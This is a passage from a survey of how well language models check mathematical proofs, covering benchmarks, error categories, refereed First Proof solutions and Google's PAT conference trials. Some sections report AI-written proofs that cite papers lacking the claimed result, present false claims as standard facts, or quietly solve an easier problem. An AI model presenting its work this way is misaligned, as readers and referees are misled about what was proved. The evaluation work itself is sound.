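GPT-5.5-xhigh missed about a quarter of the flawed proofs and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never flagged a sound proof but missed more than three in five flawed ones. Balanced F1 penalises this imbalance, so Claude Opus 4.8 comes last in the table.

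In this set of about 415 flawed proofs and 473 sound ones, roughly nine in ten of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 rejected were flawed, compared with three in four for GPT-5.5-xhigh. But more than a third of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 passed were also flawed, compared with a little under a quarter for GPT-5.5-xhigh. An author with little time to check false alarms might still prefer Claude Opus 4.8, while a referee who wants some assurance that a passed proof is sound would do better with GPT-5.5-xhigh.

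### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

To score the reasons, Kong and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each checker's report with the experts' notes. Its assessments matched those of human reviewers 96.7% of the time. On a flawed proof, a checker earns:

- 1 point for finding the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no serious false complaints
- 0.75 for finding the first fatal error but missing lesser ones or adding a few false complaints
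- 0.5 for rejecting the proof on poor grounds, such as a complaint about the wrong step
- 0 for accepting it.

Similar rules apply to flawed proofs with no fatal error. Averaged across all the models tested, the score on flawed proofs was 12.3 points lower with reasons than without, and Balanced F1 was 9.0 points lower.

A rejection on poor grounds still earns half a point, so the drop understates how often the reasons were wrong. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and scored 55.1, an average of 0.75 points per rejection. It could have reached this average by finding the main error every time and missing lesser ones, or by giving a perfect report for half of the proofs it rejected and a poor reason for the other half. The published averages do not show which is closer to the truth.

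Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.92 per rejection, the highest of any model. At most about 15% of its correct rejections could have been made for poor reasons, so when it did object to a flawed proof, its reason was usually worth reading. It may have flagged only the more obvious errors, which are easier to explain.

### The errors that models accepted

Kong and colleagues took the flawed proofs that two of the models accepted, 112 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 251 for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and sorted them by the error in each. Their categories do not separate form from meaning, but most of the subtypes fit one of the terms used here reasonably well, as the table shows.

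| Error in the accepted proof | Closest term | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | gap | 51 | 100 |
| Incomplete argument | gap | 14 | 45 |
| Computational error | syntactic | 15 | 32 |
| Wrong reference to an earlier step | syntactic | 11 | 14 |
| Misread problem | semantic | 11 | 33 |
| False mathematical statement | semantic | 5 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | semantic | 3 | 6 |
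| Misapplied theorem | semantic | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupported assumption or wrong aim | semantic | 0 | 5 |
| Other | – | 1 | 1 |

"Reasoning errors" and "structural errors" together make up 88% of the flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted and 84% of those that Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted, which the study summarizes as nearly 90%. These totals support the 2023 forecast less strongly than they seem to, because "reasoning errors" include computational slips and "structural errors" include references to the wrong earlier step. If we regroup the subtypes into gaps, syntactic errors and semantic errors, gaps account for 58% of the flawed proofs each model accepted. Syntactic errors account for 23% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's and 18% of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's, and semantic errors for 18% and 24%.

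These shares depend on how common each error was to begin with, so they don't show how often the models catch it. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 51 proofs with an unjustified leap. If 250 of the flawed proofs had such a leap, it missed about a fifth of them, which is better than its average. If only 100 did, it missed about half. Each model accepted only one proof with a misapplied theorem, but that may be because models rarely make this error, not because they are good at catching it. When the researchers classified 271 failed proofs by the same two models on their proof-writing benchmark, they found only three misapplied theorems.

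That benchmark also gives a rough idea of which errors models make often. Computational errors accounted for 1% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's failures there and 6% of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's, but for about 13% of the flawed proofs that each model accepted as a checker. If VerifierBench had a similar mix of errors, the checkers would miss computational slips more often than average, contrary to the forecast. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets contain different proofs and the experts also recorded small slips that a less thorough grader might ignore.

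Among the errors that either model missed in these proofs, gaps were more common than syntactic and semantic errors combined. An expert checking a proof that a model has accepted should therefore spend more time on steps that lack justification than on the algebra.

GPT-5.5-xhigh's false alarms also mostly concerned missing reasons. It rejected 95 sound proofs, and Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness. The model had objected to conventional omissions, equivalent formulations, or harmless choices of notation. In one of the study's examples, a checker rejects a valid argument about stability because it uses a standard linear approximation without rederiving it.

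The instructions probably encouraged this. They told the checker to judge conservatively when a step was plausible but insufficiently justified, and the scoring counted any substantive issue it listed as a rejection. Yet GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 51 proofs with unjustified leaps under the same instructions. If it were only too strict, it should have caught nearly all of these. It seems to have had trouble telling which missing steps matter, and changing how strict the prompt is would mostly replace one kind of mistake with the other.

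### Proving and checking

Kong and colleagues tested whether models that prove theorems well also check proofs well, using 31 doctoral-level problems that appear in both their proof-writing benchmark and VerifierBench. They measured checking on 91 proofs of these problems. To grade the proofs that the models wrote, they used a specialised verifier they had trained on expert annotations. The table shows six of the eleven models and settings, with checking scores that take reasons into account.

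| Model | Proof-writing score | Sound proofs accepted | Score on flawed proofs | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 62.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.8 | 96.5 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 68.5 | 63.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 58.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 95.9 | 32.5 | 48.5 |

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Proof writing had a correlation of only 0.214 with overall checking, 0.784 with the score on flawed proofs and −0.492 with accepting sound proofs. Better provers caught more errors but also tended to reject more sound proofs, so their overall scores were not much better. GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote the best proofs and rejected nearly half of the sound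 ones it checked.

With only eleven entries, two of which are the same model at different settings, the 0.214 and the −0.492 could easily be due to chance, but the 0.784 is unlikely to be. Pandit and colleagues saw a similar pattern on olympiad problems, where the checkers that accepted nearly every step were roughly the ones worst at solving hard problems. A checker seems to need some ability to prove things in order to catch errors, but that ability does not enable it to judge when an omission is acceptable.

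Pandit and colleagues also report that checking a solution is easier than writing one. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model wrote correctly with the share it judged correctly when checking its own solution, and the second share was usually higher. However, the two shares would be equal even if the model approved every step, because its verdicts would be right on exactly the steps it wrote correctly. To score higher as a checker, it only needs to flag more incorrect steps than correct ones.

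### Newer models and differing standards

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since Kong and colleagues ran their tests. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for four of them on two of the olympiad benchmarks. The models had no reference solutions, and on IMO-GradingBench only full marks counted as correct.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy, Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy, IMO-GradingBench |
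|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |

None of the four models matched the 89.7% that GPT-5 had scored on Hard2Verify a year earlier. This suggests that models have improved much less at checking olympiad proofs in that time than at writing them. The lower scores don't show that checking has become worse, because the two studies used different prompts and limits on reasoning. The results also don't show how these models would do on university-level proofs, where the best earlier checkers missed a quarter of the flawed ones.

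Comparisons between benchmarks are even less precise, because graders set different standards. Suppose a proof's only fault is a small slip that the author could fix in a line. The Open Proof Corpus judges might accept it, because their guidelines allowed some minor omissions and mistakes in a correct proof. An IMO-GradingBench expert might give it 6 points, which Grayzel counts as a pass and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count as a failure. On Hard2Verify and VerifierBench, it would count as flawed. A checker that ignores such slips would therefore appear more accurate on the Open Proof Corpus than on Hard2Verify or VerifierBench.

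Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tried to avoid human standards by using Lean to label proofs. A model writes each step in both ordinary language and Lean. If Lean rejects a step, that step and all later ones count as incorrect, unless a second model decides that the error is only in the Lean code. On 200 such proofs, each of the four models matched the labels on every step for 72% to 80% of the proofs. In one set of runs, all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs.

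One published example suggests that this may come from errors in the labels rather than a blind spot that the models share. The proof concerns 1,985 numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, and it sorts them into 512 classes so that the product of any two numbers in the same class is a square. Step 5 claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs whose product is a square. If n is at most 512, the claim holds even with no pairs. If n is larger, two of the numbers share a class. Setting them aside leaves n − 2 numbers, so by induction the total is at least 1 + (n − 2 − 512)/2 = (n − 512)/2 pairs. The written step outlines this valid argument, but the label calls the step unjustified.

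Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol accepted step 5 and first objected at step 6. Step 6 wrongly counts the square roots of the products as if every pair had a different one, but 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 are both 4². The researchers' own audit suggests that other sound steps were also labeled as errors. They showed Claude Opus 5 a sample of 60 steps from the two most common classes of mathematical error, without the labels, and it judged 26 sound. They attribute most of these cases to correct steps whose Lean code had failed.

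## Research papers with known errors

Unlike competition and examination problems, which are short and self-contained, a research paper can run to dozens of pages, rely on theorems from other papers and leave out whatever its specialist readers already know. Testing whether a language model can find errors in such papers requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers have either collected errors that authors later admitted or asked specialists to referee new proofs.

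### Withdrawn and corrected papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with a collection called SPOT. Son and colleagues started with about 14,000 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, and with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They used GPT-4o to remove reports that gave no specific location in the paper or that a reader could confirm only with outside material. They then dropped older papers, which the models might have seen in training, and kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged. After two rounds of checking by annotators, 83 papers with 91 errors remained. The papers cover ten fields, and 37 of the errors are in equations or proofs. Many of the others are duplicated images or inconsistent data.

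Each model received a whole paper, including its figures, and had to list the errors and their locations. A reported error counted as correct only if it matched a known error in both location and description. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models. It caught 21.1% of the known errors, and 6.1% of the errors it reported were correct. These rates imply that it reported about 300 errors across the 83 papers, of which about 19 were correct.

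o3's overall scores are lower than its scores on mathematics because it found none of the duplicated images. With four attempts at each paper, it found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors at least once, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 36.4%. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each found less than 5%. On the 48 papers whose errors don't depend on figures, o3 found 34.6% of the errors in a single run, compared with 61.1% in at least one of four runs.

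An expert also reviewed what o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged in one withdrawn mathematics paper. Petersen and Tommasi had withdrawn it because of a gap in the arguments for two central theorems. Both models missed the gap and flagged only Section 3, the one part it did not affect. There, o3 wrongly flagged a "−ℓ" as extra in one term of a formula based on the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a result about modular forms. The expert pointed out that the formula may look different from the version in common internet sources, and that seeing why the two agree takes a real understanding of several subjects.

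### Errors that authors disclosed in later versions

SPOT has few mathematical errors, and the models tested on it are now old. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection, ArxivMathGradingBench. They searched mathematics preprints from 2023 to 2025 for author comments on new versions that mention fixing a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. They then checked candidates by hand until they had 100 papers, which contain 109 known errors.

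One of the papers, by Guillaume Rond, compares real algebraic surfaces. Its Lemma 5 depends on showing that one set lies inside another, larger set defined by two equations. Rond later explained that the proof had not considered one of these equations, Im(w) = 0, and that the inclusion fails. The mistake affected the main result, and Rond no longer knew whether that result was true. A reader could find this error by checking both equations in the definition of the larger set. Other comments are much less informative. One mentions only "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma, so the label records where the errors were without describing them.

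The plain checker was GPT-5.4 mini, a small model that read the whole PDF and returned a list of error locations. Barkallah and colleagues ran it eight times on each paper and pooled the lists. The pooled lists still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and included several locations per paper that matched none of them.

These extra flags make the checker's precision hard to measure. Suppose it flags six places in a paper, and one is the lemma the author later corrected. The measured precision is one in six. But two of the other places may also be wrong, and the author may have fixed them without saying so or never noticed them. The true precision would then be three in six. Barkallah and colleagues therefore describe their precision figures as lower bounds. This assumes that the checker found the actual error in every match, which the scoring cannot guarantee. A checker that flags Lemma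 5 for a bad reason gets the same credit as one that identifies the missing equation, and pooling eight lists gives it more chances to flag the right lemma by luck.

In MathErrataBench, a newer collection, checkers must explain each error as well as locate it. The K2 Team, which develops open models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the collection in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It contains 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, with 717 issues drawn mainly from corrections in later versions. It excludes typos and routine omitted algebra, so almost all the issues are semantic errors or gaps. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades whether a checker's report matches a listed issue.

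In one run per paper, GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues. The next four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM-5.3, found between 51% and 54%, though Sol and Fable ran at a medium reasoning setting and the others at their maximum. The table shows what the eleven models caught on average.

| Kind of issue | Number | Found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem that claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
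| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
| Text that claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Other false assertion | 35 | 32% |

Some errors are missing or violated premises, as in the open-interval example, where a theorem's conditions fail. Models found these errors somewhat less often than broken steps.

Every model found a larger share of the serious issues than of issues in general, and GPT-6 Astra found 45 of the 47 serious ones. The K2 Team calls an issue serious if repairing it would need an essentially new proof or a major loss of content, or if no repair is known. Frieder and colleagues expected models to overlook complex errors. These results contradict that expectation if "complex" means hard to repair, but an error that is hard to repair can be easy to see, as when a theorem has a simple counterexample.

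An author who wants a paper free of errors needs a checker that finds every issue, and the models were weaker at this. GPT-6 Astra found every listed issue in 92 of the 200 papers, and no other model did so in more than 49. The eleven models combined still missed 72 issues, of which 57 were minor and one was serious.

The scores also don't count false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven. GPT-6 Astra's roughly 3,000 reports matched 555 issues on the list, so most of the reports probably didn't match any listed issue. Some of the unmatched reports may describe real errors, but the K2 Team did not measure how many.

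### Refereed answers to unpublished questions

Authors' corrections show only some of the errors in a paper, and the corrected version may have been in a model's training data. The First Proof project avoids both problems by having specialists referee new proofs. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the project's first batch of ten questions, which came from their own research and whose answers they had never made public (*First Proof*, 2026). They kept the answers encrypted for a short time while others tried the questions.

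*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) added formal grading. It gave ten new unpublished problems to four AI systems, which returned 39 solutions. About 30 specialists refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and every solution had at least two referees. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. If they were unsure whether an error was minor or major, they had to consider whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

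Abouzaid and colleagues report a recurring complaint that the solutions worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that do not contain the claimed result. For a problem by Larry Guth on maps between four-dimensional rectangles, one system quoted a theorem that was essentially equivalent to the problem, so the proof followed at once. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such statement. A checker that accepted the citation without looking it up would find nothing wrong with the proof.

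Another solution relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence. The referees could not find this fact in the literature. They thought it was probably true, spent a long time exploring ideas for a proof, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. This comes close to what Fallis called a universally untraversed gap, a step that no mathematician has ever verified.

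Barkallah and colleagues turned the referees' reports into a second benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench. They excluded one system whose proofs had too many errors and kept solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. GPT-5.5 merged the reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each tied to a passage in the proof and a description of what is wrong. A checker gets credit only if its objection matches the description.

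The plain checker here was GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. Its instructions were to confirm that the proof addressed the assigned problem, look up cited definitions, check how the proof used each cited result, and try to find counterexamples. It could search the web, except for GitHub and the First Proof website. It found about 13 of the 24 errors (a recall of 0.54), with a precision of 0.76.

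Running the same checker several times and pooling its flags barely raised the catch rate. In SPOT, by contrast, o3 found about twice as many errors in four attempts as in one. The errors GPT-5.5 missed were apparently not chance oversights, so another run is unlikely to find them. Barkallah and colleagues did better by splitting each proof into blocks and checking each block separately.

With only 24 errors, the catch rate is uncertain. Even if the errors were independent, catching 13 of 24 would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The selection of proofs also inflates the precision, since only 3 of the 16 contain no real error and several of the others have obvious flaws. Leaving out the excluded system, 13 solutions in the second batch received a verdict of rejection or major revisions, and ten of these were rejections. One of the ten included a plain statement that the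 main result had not been proved, and another proved a weaker theorem than the one set.

Some flags counted as wrong may have been right. Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list as complete, but a referee who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to record every smaller one.

### What a specialist sees

One solution in the second batch fails because of a single word. Problem 5 concerns a curve that changes randomly over time according to a heat equation with noise. An *invariant measure* is a probability distribution over curves such that a curve which starts with this distribution still has it at every later time. The problem was to prove or disprove that the process has at most one invariant measure.

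ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly showed that an invariant measure μ exists. To show that μ is unique, the model cited a result about absolute continuity. A distribution is *absolutely continuous* with respect to μ if it gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under μ. The model used the result as if the distribution of the process, suitably averaged over time, had this property for every starting curve.

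This would be very useful for proving that μ is the only invariant measure. If the process starts from another invariant measure ν, its distribution remains ν forever. So if every starting curve leads to a distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, then ν must be too, and it could not be concentrated on a set of μ-measure zero.

But the property holds only from *almost* every starting curve, so there may be exceptions, which together have probability zero under μ. A second invariant measure could put all its probability on these exceptions. This happens in a much simpler process, whose positions are the points of the interval [0,1] and the separate point 2. From any point in the interval, the process jumps to a uniformly random point in the interval, and from 2 it stays at 2. The uniform distribution on [0,1] is invariant, and the property holds from every starting point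 except 2, which has probability zero under that distribution. However, the measure that puts all its probability on 2 is also invariant.

The solution reads equally well with "every" or "almost every", and this property appears in it as the "key point". A reader has to know or look up the cited result to see the error. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

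Definitions can hide errors in the same way. Problem 10 asks for a proof that certain von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators on a Hilbert space, have a property called proper proximality. The underlying theory, due to Ding, Kunnawalkam Elayavalli and Peterson, uses objects called boundary pieces. One solution defines a boundary piece as a hereditary C*-subalgebra (a certain kind of operator algebra) that is preserved by the left and right actions of the algebra M, and treats its elements as compact in the argument. The referees objected that this definition of the theory's boundary pieces is incorrect and imprecise.

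An author may define a term however they like, so the definition itself isn't false. The error arises when the proof relies on theorems from the literature, which hold for boundary pieces under the original definition. A specialist who knows that definition will notice the difference immediately. A checker with web access could in principle notice it too, but it would have to look up the term even though the paper's definition gives no sign of being wrong.

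Some of the errors could be found without such knowledge. A referee rejected two inequalities in a solution to Guth's problem by enlarging both rectangles by a factor c. Counting powers of c shows that the left sides grow by a factor of c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every size.

### Errors that leave no mark on the page

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts the failures in First Proof's first batch into four kinds, using comments from the mathematicians who set the questions. A *fabricated citation* is the easiest to expose, since a reader can look for the source. The other three can occur in a proof whose citations are genuine.

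One kind of error is *premise smuggling*, in which a proof asserts a substantial claim as if it were background knowledge. Martin Hairer had asked whether a certain measure from quantum field theory, known as Φ⁴₃, is equivalent to a shifted copy of itself. Two measures are equivalent if they agree on which events have probability zero. The model wrote that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". From this it deduced that the answer was yes. The claim is false in three dimensions, and so is the answer. The Φ⁴₃ measure and its shifted copy are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. Every inference after the false claim was valid, so checking the logic line by line would not have revealed the error.

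In a *silent reformulation*, the model solves an easier problem than the one set. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a random process that moves between states, with a particular long-run distribution. The question ruled out trivial constructions that use this distribution to define the chain's moves, but the model gave a standard construction of that kind. Every step in such a proof may be correct, so a checker has to compare the result with the question. In a research paper, the corresponding fault is a theorem that claims more than its proof shows.

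The last kind is a *local-to-global gap*. Mohammed Abouzaid asked about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The model correctly smoothed it near each corner, but never checked that the separate smoothings agree where they overlap. A reader who checks the proof one step at a time can approve every step, because the missing argument is not part of any of them.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then tried to detect smuggled premises automatically. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight failed, and a manual audit found at least one smuggled premise in each. Their detector first searched for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument". A second model then checked whether each marked sentence made a substantial claim without support. It confirmed five sentences. The manual audit also counted all five as smuggled premises, but they came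 from only four of the eight proofs.

The other four proofs had no telltale phrase at the point of the error. They applied a real theorem outside its conditions, or carried over a calculation that was valid only in another setting. One used the ordinary expansion of a power of a sum, which needs correction terms in the Φ⁴₃ theory. The detector's first stage looked only at wording, so it could not find these errors however good the second model was. Eight proofs by one mid-range model are too few to show much about how common each kind of error is, but the misses closely match the 2023 expectation that attention to the surface would find errors the wording gives away but could miss a misapplied theorem.

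### Errors that nobody has noticed

SPOT, ArxivMathGradingBench and MathErrataBench rely mostly on errors that a person found and an author acknowledged. Errors that no reader has noticed cannot be collected this way, although they are the kind an author or referee would most like a checker to find. Known errors may be easier to find than unnoticed ones, since somebody has already found them. But models and people could overlook different errors, in which case a checker might do better on unnoticed errors than these scores suggest.

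These collections also lack error-free papers for comparison, because it is hard to certify that a fifty-page paper has no errors, so they cannot give a false-alarm rate for whole papers. FirstProofGradingBench does include correct proofs, but only three.

Researchers can study unnoticed errors by running a checker on published papers and having experts examine what it flags. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports such a test on AI research papers, covering mistakes in general and not only those in proofs. Experts examined 316 flags from a checker based on GPT-5 and confirmed about 263 of them (83.2%). Son and colleagues had scored every flag outside SPOT's list as false, after experts who reviewed the flags on two papers found only one genuine error among the unlisted ones. For a checker as good as the one based on GPT-5, that rule could count many correct flags as false alarms. The expert review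 of the GPT-5 checker's flags measures its precision but not its catch rate, which would have required the experts to find the errors it missed.

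## Reports from authors, conferences and users

Outside benchmarks, authors use language models to check papers they are about to submit, and readers use them to check published papers. Their reports cover current research and include previously unnoticed errors. The reports can show that a model found an error, but not how many it missed, because nobody knows how many errors these papers contain.

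### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Several computer science conferences have offered their authors a free review by the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which Google built on its Gemini models. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*.

They wanted to improve on two simpler methods. The first is to give the whole paper to a model once, but checking a long proof may take more reasoning than a model can produce in one run. The second is to run the model many times, which catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. In their example, each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten runs, a person has about 100 possible problems to sort through, of which one, on average, is a critical error. If the runs are independent, there is about a 35% chance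 that none of them found a critical error.

PAT works in four steps:

1. A model divides the paper into segments. Each segment is a set of pages with a common theme, such as the theory or the experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be consecutive.
2. The same model decides how much computing each segment gets, depending on how dense and complex it is.
3. Reviewing models check the segments. Each concentrates on one segment but receives the full paper as context.
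4. A final model merges the reports and removes duplicates. It also searches Google to catch invented papers and theorems.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on part of SPOT, the collection of papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged. They kept the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with errors in equations or proofs, 29 such errors in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 16 of them (55.2%) in a single run, while PAT, using the same model, caught 26 (89.7%). The 34% improvement reported in the abstract is a difference in percentage points. PAT caught about 60% more errors.

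Another model graded the reports on whether any complaint was logically equivalent to the known error, and one of the researchers checked every grade. Neither score is comparable with o3's 21.1%, because SPOT's original grader was stricter and the full collection is broader.

Jayaram and colleagues give no precision for either method, so a report with fifty complaints would count as a success if one of them matched a known error. They argued that PAT would keep precision higher than repeated runs do, but they didn't include repeated runs in the comparison. Without them, the gain might come from the extra computing and not from the division into segments. The errors were also public knowledge, and PAT's last step searches Google, which could turn up a withdrawal notice. The researchers don't mention blocking such notices.

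In one example, PAT did more than read a proof superficially. A paper on dual Banach spaces claimed that certain real-linear maps are completely contractive. A map is contractive if it never increases the size of a vector, and completely contractive if the same holds when it is applied to every entry of a matrix of any size. Complex-linear maps between spaces of this kind are completely contractive whenever they are contractive, which may be why the claim looked plausible. The single run of Gemini accepted the claim, but PAT constructed a counterexample. The error was fatal to the paper's main theorem.

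Jayaram and colleagues conclude that a preprint server would have caught more than half of these errors in advance if it had run one model call on every submission. An author would still have had to tell the right complaint from the wrong ones. The model would also have raised complaints about sound papers, which the test did not include.

### The trials at STOC and ICML

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and its papers are full of proofs. Authors planning to submit to STOC 2026 could send in a draft by 1 November 2025 and get an automated review before the final deadline. According to STOC's *Experimental Program*, the review was optional and the committee that selects papers would not see it. The program's terms also warned that the tool lacked knowledge of each area's standard and folklore results, so it might wrongly flag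 a proof that used them without mentioning them.

Each review contained a summary, a list of possible mistakes and a list of minor corrections. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, who helped lead the project, report that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the trial (*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, 2025).

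The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a larger trial from 14 to 26 January 2026. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers, taking around 30 minutes for each. That is equivalent to a little under a fifth of the 24,371 submissions ICML received that year. By then, Google had extended the tool to comment on experiments as well as proofs. Both trials used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is older than the model in the SPOT test, so the 89.7% figure does not describe the tool used in these trials.

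The table shows the survey results that Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues published for both conferences.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Said it improved clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Found the feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
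| Said it found a significant theoretical gap | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of it | – | 31% |

A gap counted as "significant" if it took more than an hour to fix. The 35.4% for ICML covers only authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% covers only those whose papers contained experiments. The researchers suggest that ICML had a higher rate of theoretical gaps than STOC because its papers are less rigorous.

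The first three rows measure satisfaction, and the fourth comes closest to measuring accuracy. About 44% of the STOC respondents did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet nearly all would use the tool again. These answers are compatible because an expert can dismiss a wrong complaint about their own proof fairly quickly, and finding one real error before the deadline is worth many dismissals. Most respondents did not report a significant gap, so much of their satisfaction must have come from smaller corrections and clearer writing. Someone outside the field might value the same review much less, because they could not tell which complaints were right.

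No independent expert checked the errors the tool reported, so the trials can't be used to calculate its precision or catch rate. Even the share of authors whose proofs had a significant gap is based on their own judgement of what the tool had found and how long the repair took.

The satisfaction figures also vary between publications. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff give the share at STOC who found the feedback helpful as 97%, while ICML's announcement of its own trial gives the STOC figure as 94%. For ICML, the retrospective reports that 73.3% of 869 respondents (about 637 people) rated the feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful, while the table gives 90.7% of 733 respondents (about 665 people). Leaving out some responses cannot increase the number of satisfied people, so the two ICML figures must count different things.

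Authors chose whether to take part. At STOC so many did that this choice probably had little effect on the results, but the ICML participants may have been unusually keen on such tools. Authors also chose whether to answer the survey. ICML received about one response for every five papers reviewed, and Cohen-Addad and Woodruff's STOC percentages cover only people who agreed to have their feedback published.

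Authors described many kinds of error. Some were syntactic, such as inconsistent variable names, missing absolute value signs, inequalities pointing the wrong way and indices off by one. Others were incorrectly applied inequalities and logical gaps. One STOC author had misapplied a tool, which made the proof entirely incorrect. The author called it an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had gone unnoticed for months, but fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages. The algorithms researcher Vijay Vazirani reported a "subtle though fatal bug" in an algorithm, which he repaired in time. In another paper, PAT found a contradiction in the proof of a simple lemma. The lemma was true but the proof was invalid, so PAT had not approved the argument just because its conclusion was true.

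Authors also reported that, in its reviews, the tool often made mistakes about dates and recent work, misread PDFs and declared valid arguments incorrect. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues say they have dealt with the first two faults and are still working on the third, which matters most for checking proofs.

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has since offered the tool to authors submitting in 2026 (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) later offered it too.

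### A flaw in a cryptography paper

A preprint on succinct non-interactive arguments, or SNARGs, provides a well-documented example of the kind of error a model can find. A SNARG is a short message that convinces a computer that a claim is true, for example that a long calculation has a certain result, without the computer having to redo the calculation. In the preprint, the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev claimed to construct SNARGs for all of NP, a very broad class of problems, assuming only that a problem called learning with errors is hard to solve. Researchers had been trying for decades to base SNARGs on standard assumptions of this kind.

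*When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) reports that the community celebrated Guan and Yogev's result, but a few days later Guan announced that the paper had a bug they did not know how to fix. They eventually removed the main claim and kept other parts of the work. Guan, Yogev and David Woodruff of Google explain in their section of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) that a Gemini-based review had found the bug.

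The paper's method uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, called a shadow. Two valid proofs share a "local view" if they agree on the part under inspection, and the paper's definition requires such proofs to have identical shadows for *every* choice of the random numbers. The paper's construction achieves this only with high probability, so the shadows may differ for a few choices.

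An attacker can look for these exceptions, although someone who drew the random numbers honestly would be unlikely to hit one. The paper's security argument depends on a proof's shadow being fixed once the sender has committed to the proof. By choosing random numbers that hit an exception, the attacker could break this link and produce a convincing argument for a false statement.

The proof of the main theorem therefore relied on a property that the construction does not have. This semantic error resembles the First Proof error in which "almost every" became "every", except that here the preprint contains both the definition and the construction, so carefully comparing them was enough to reveal the mismatch.

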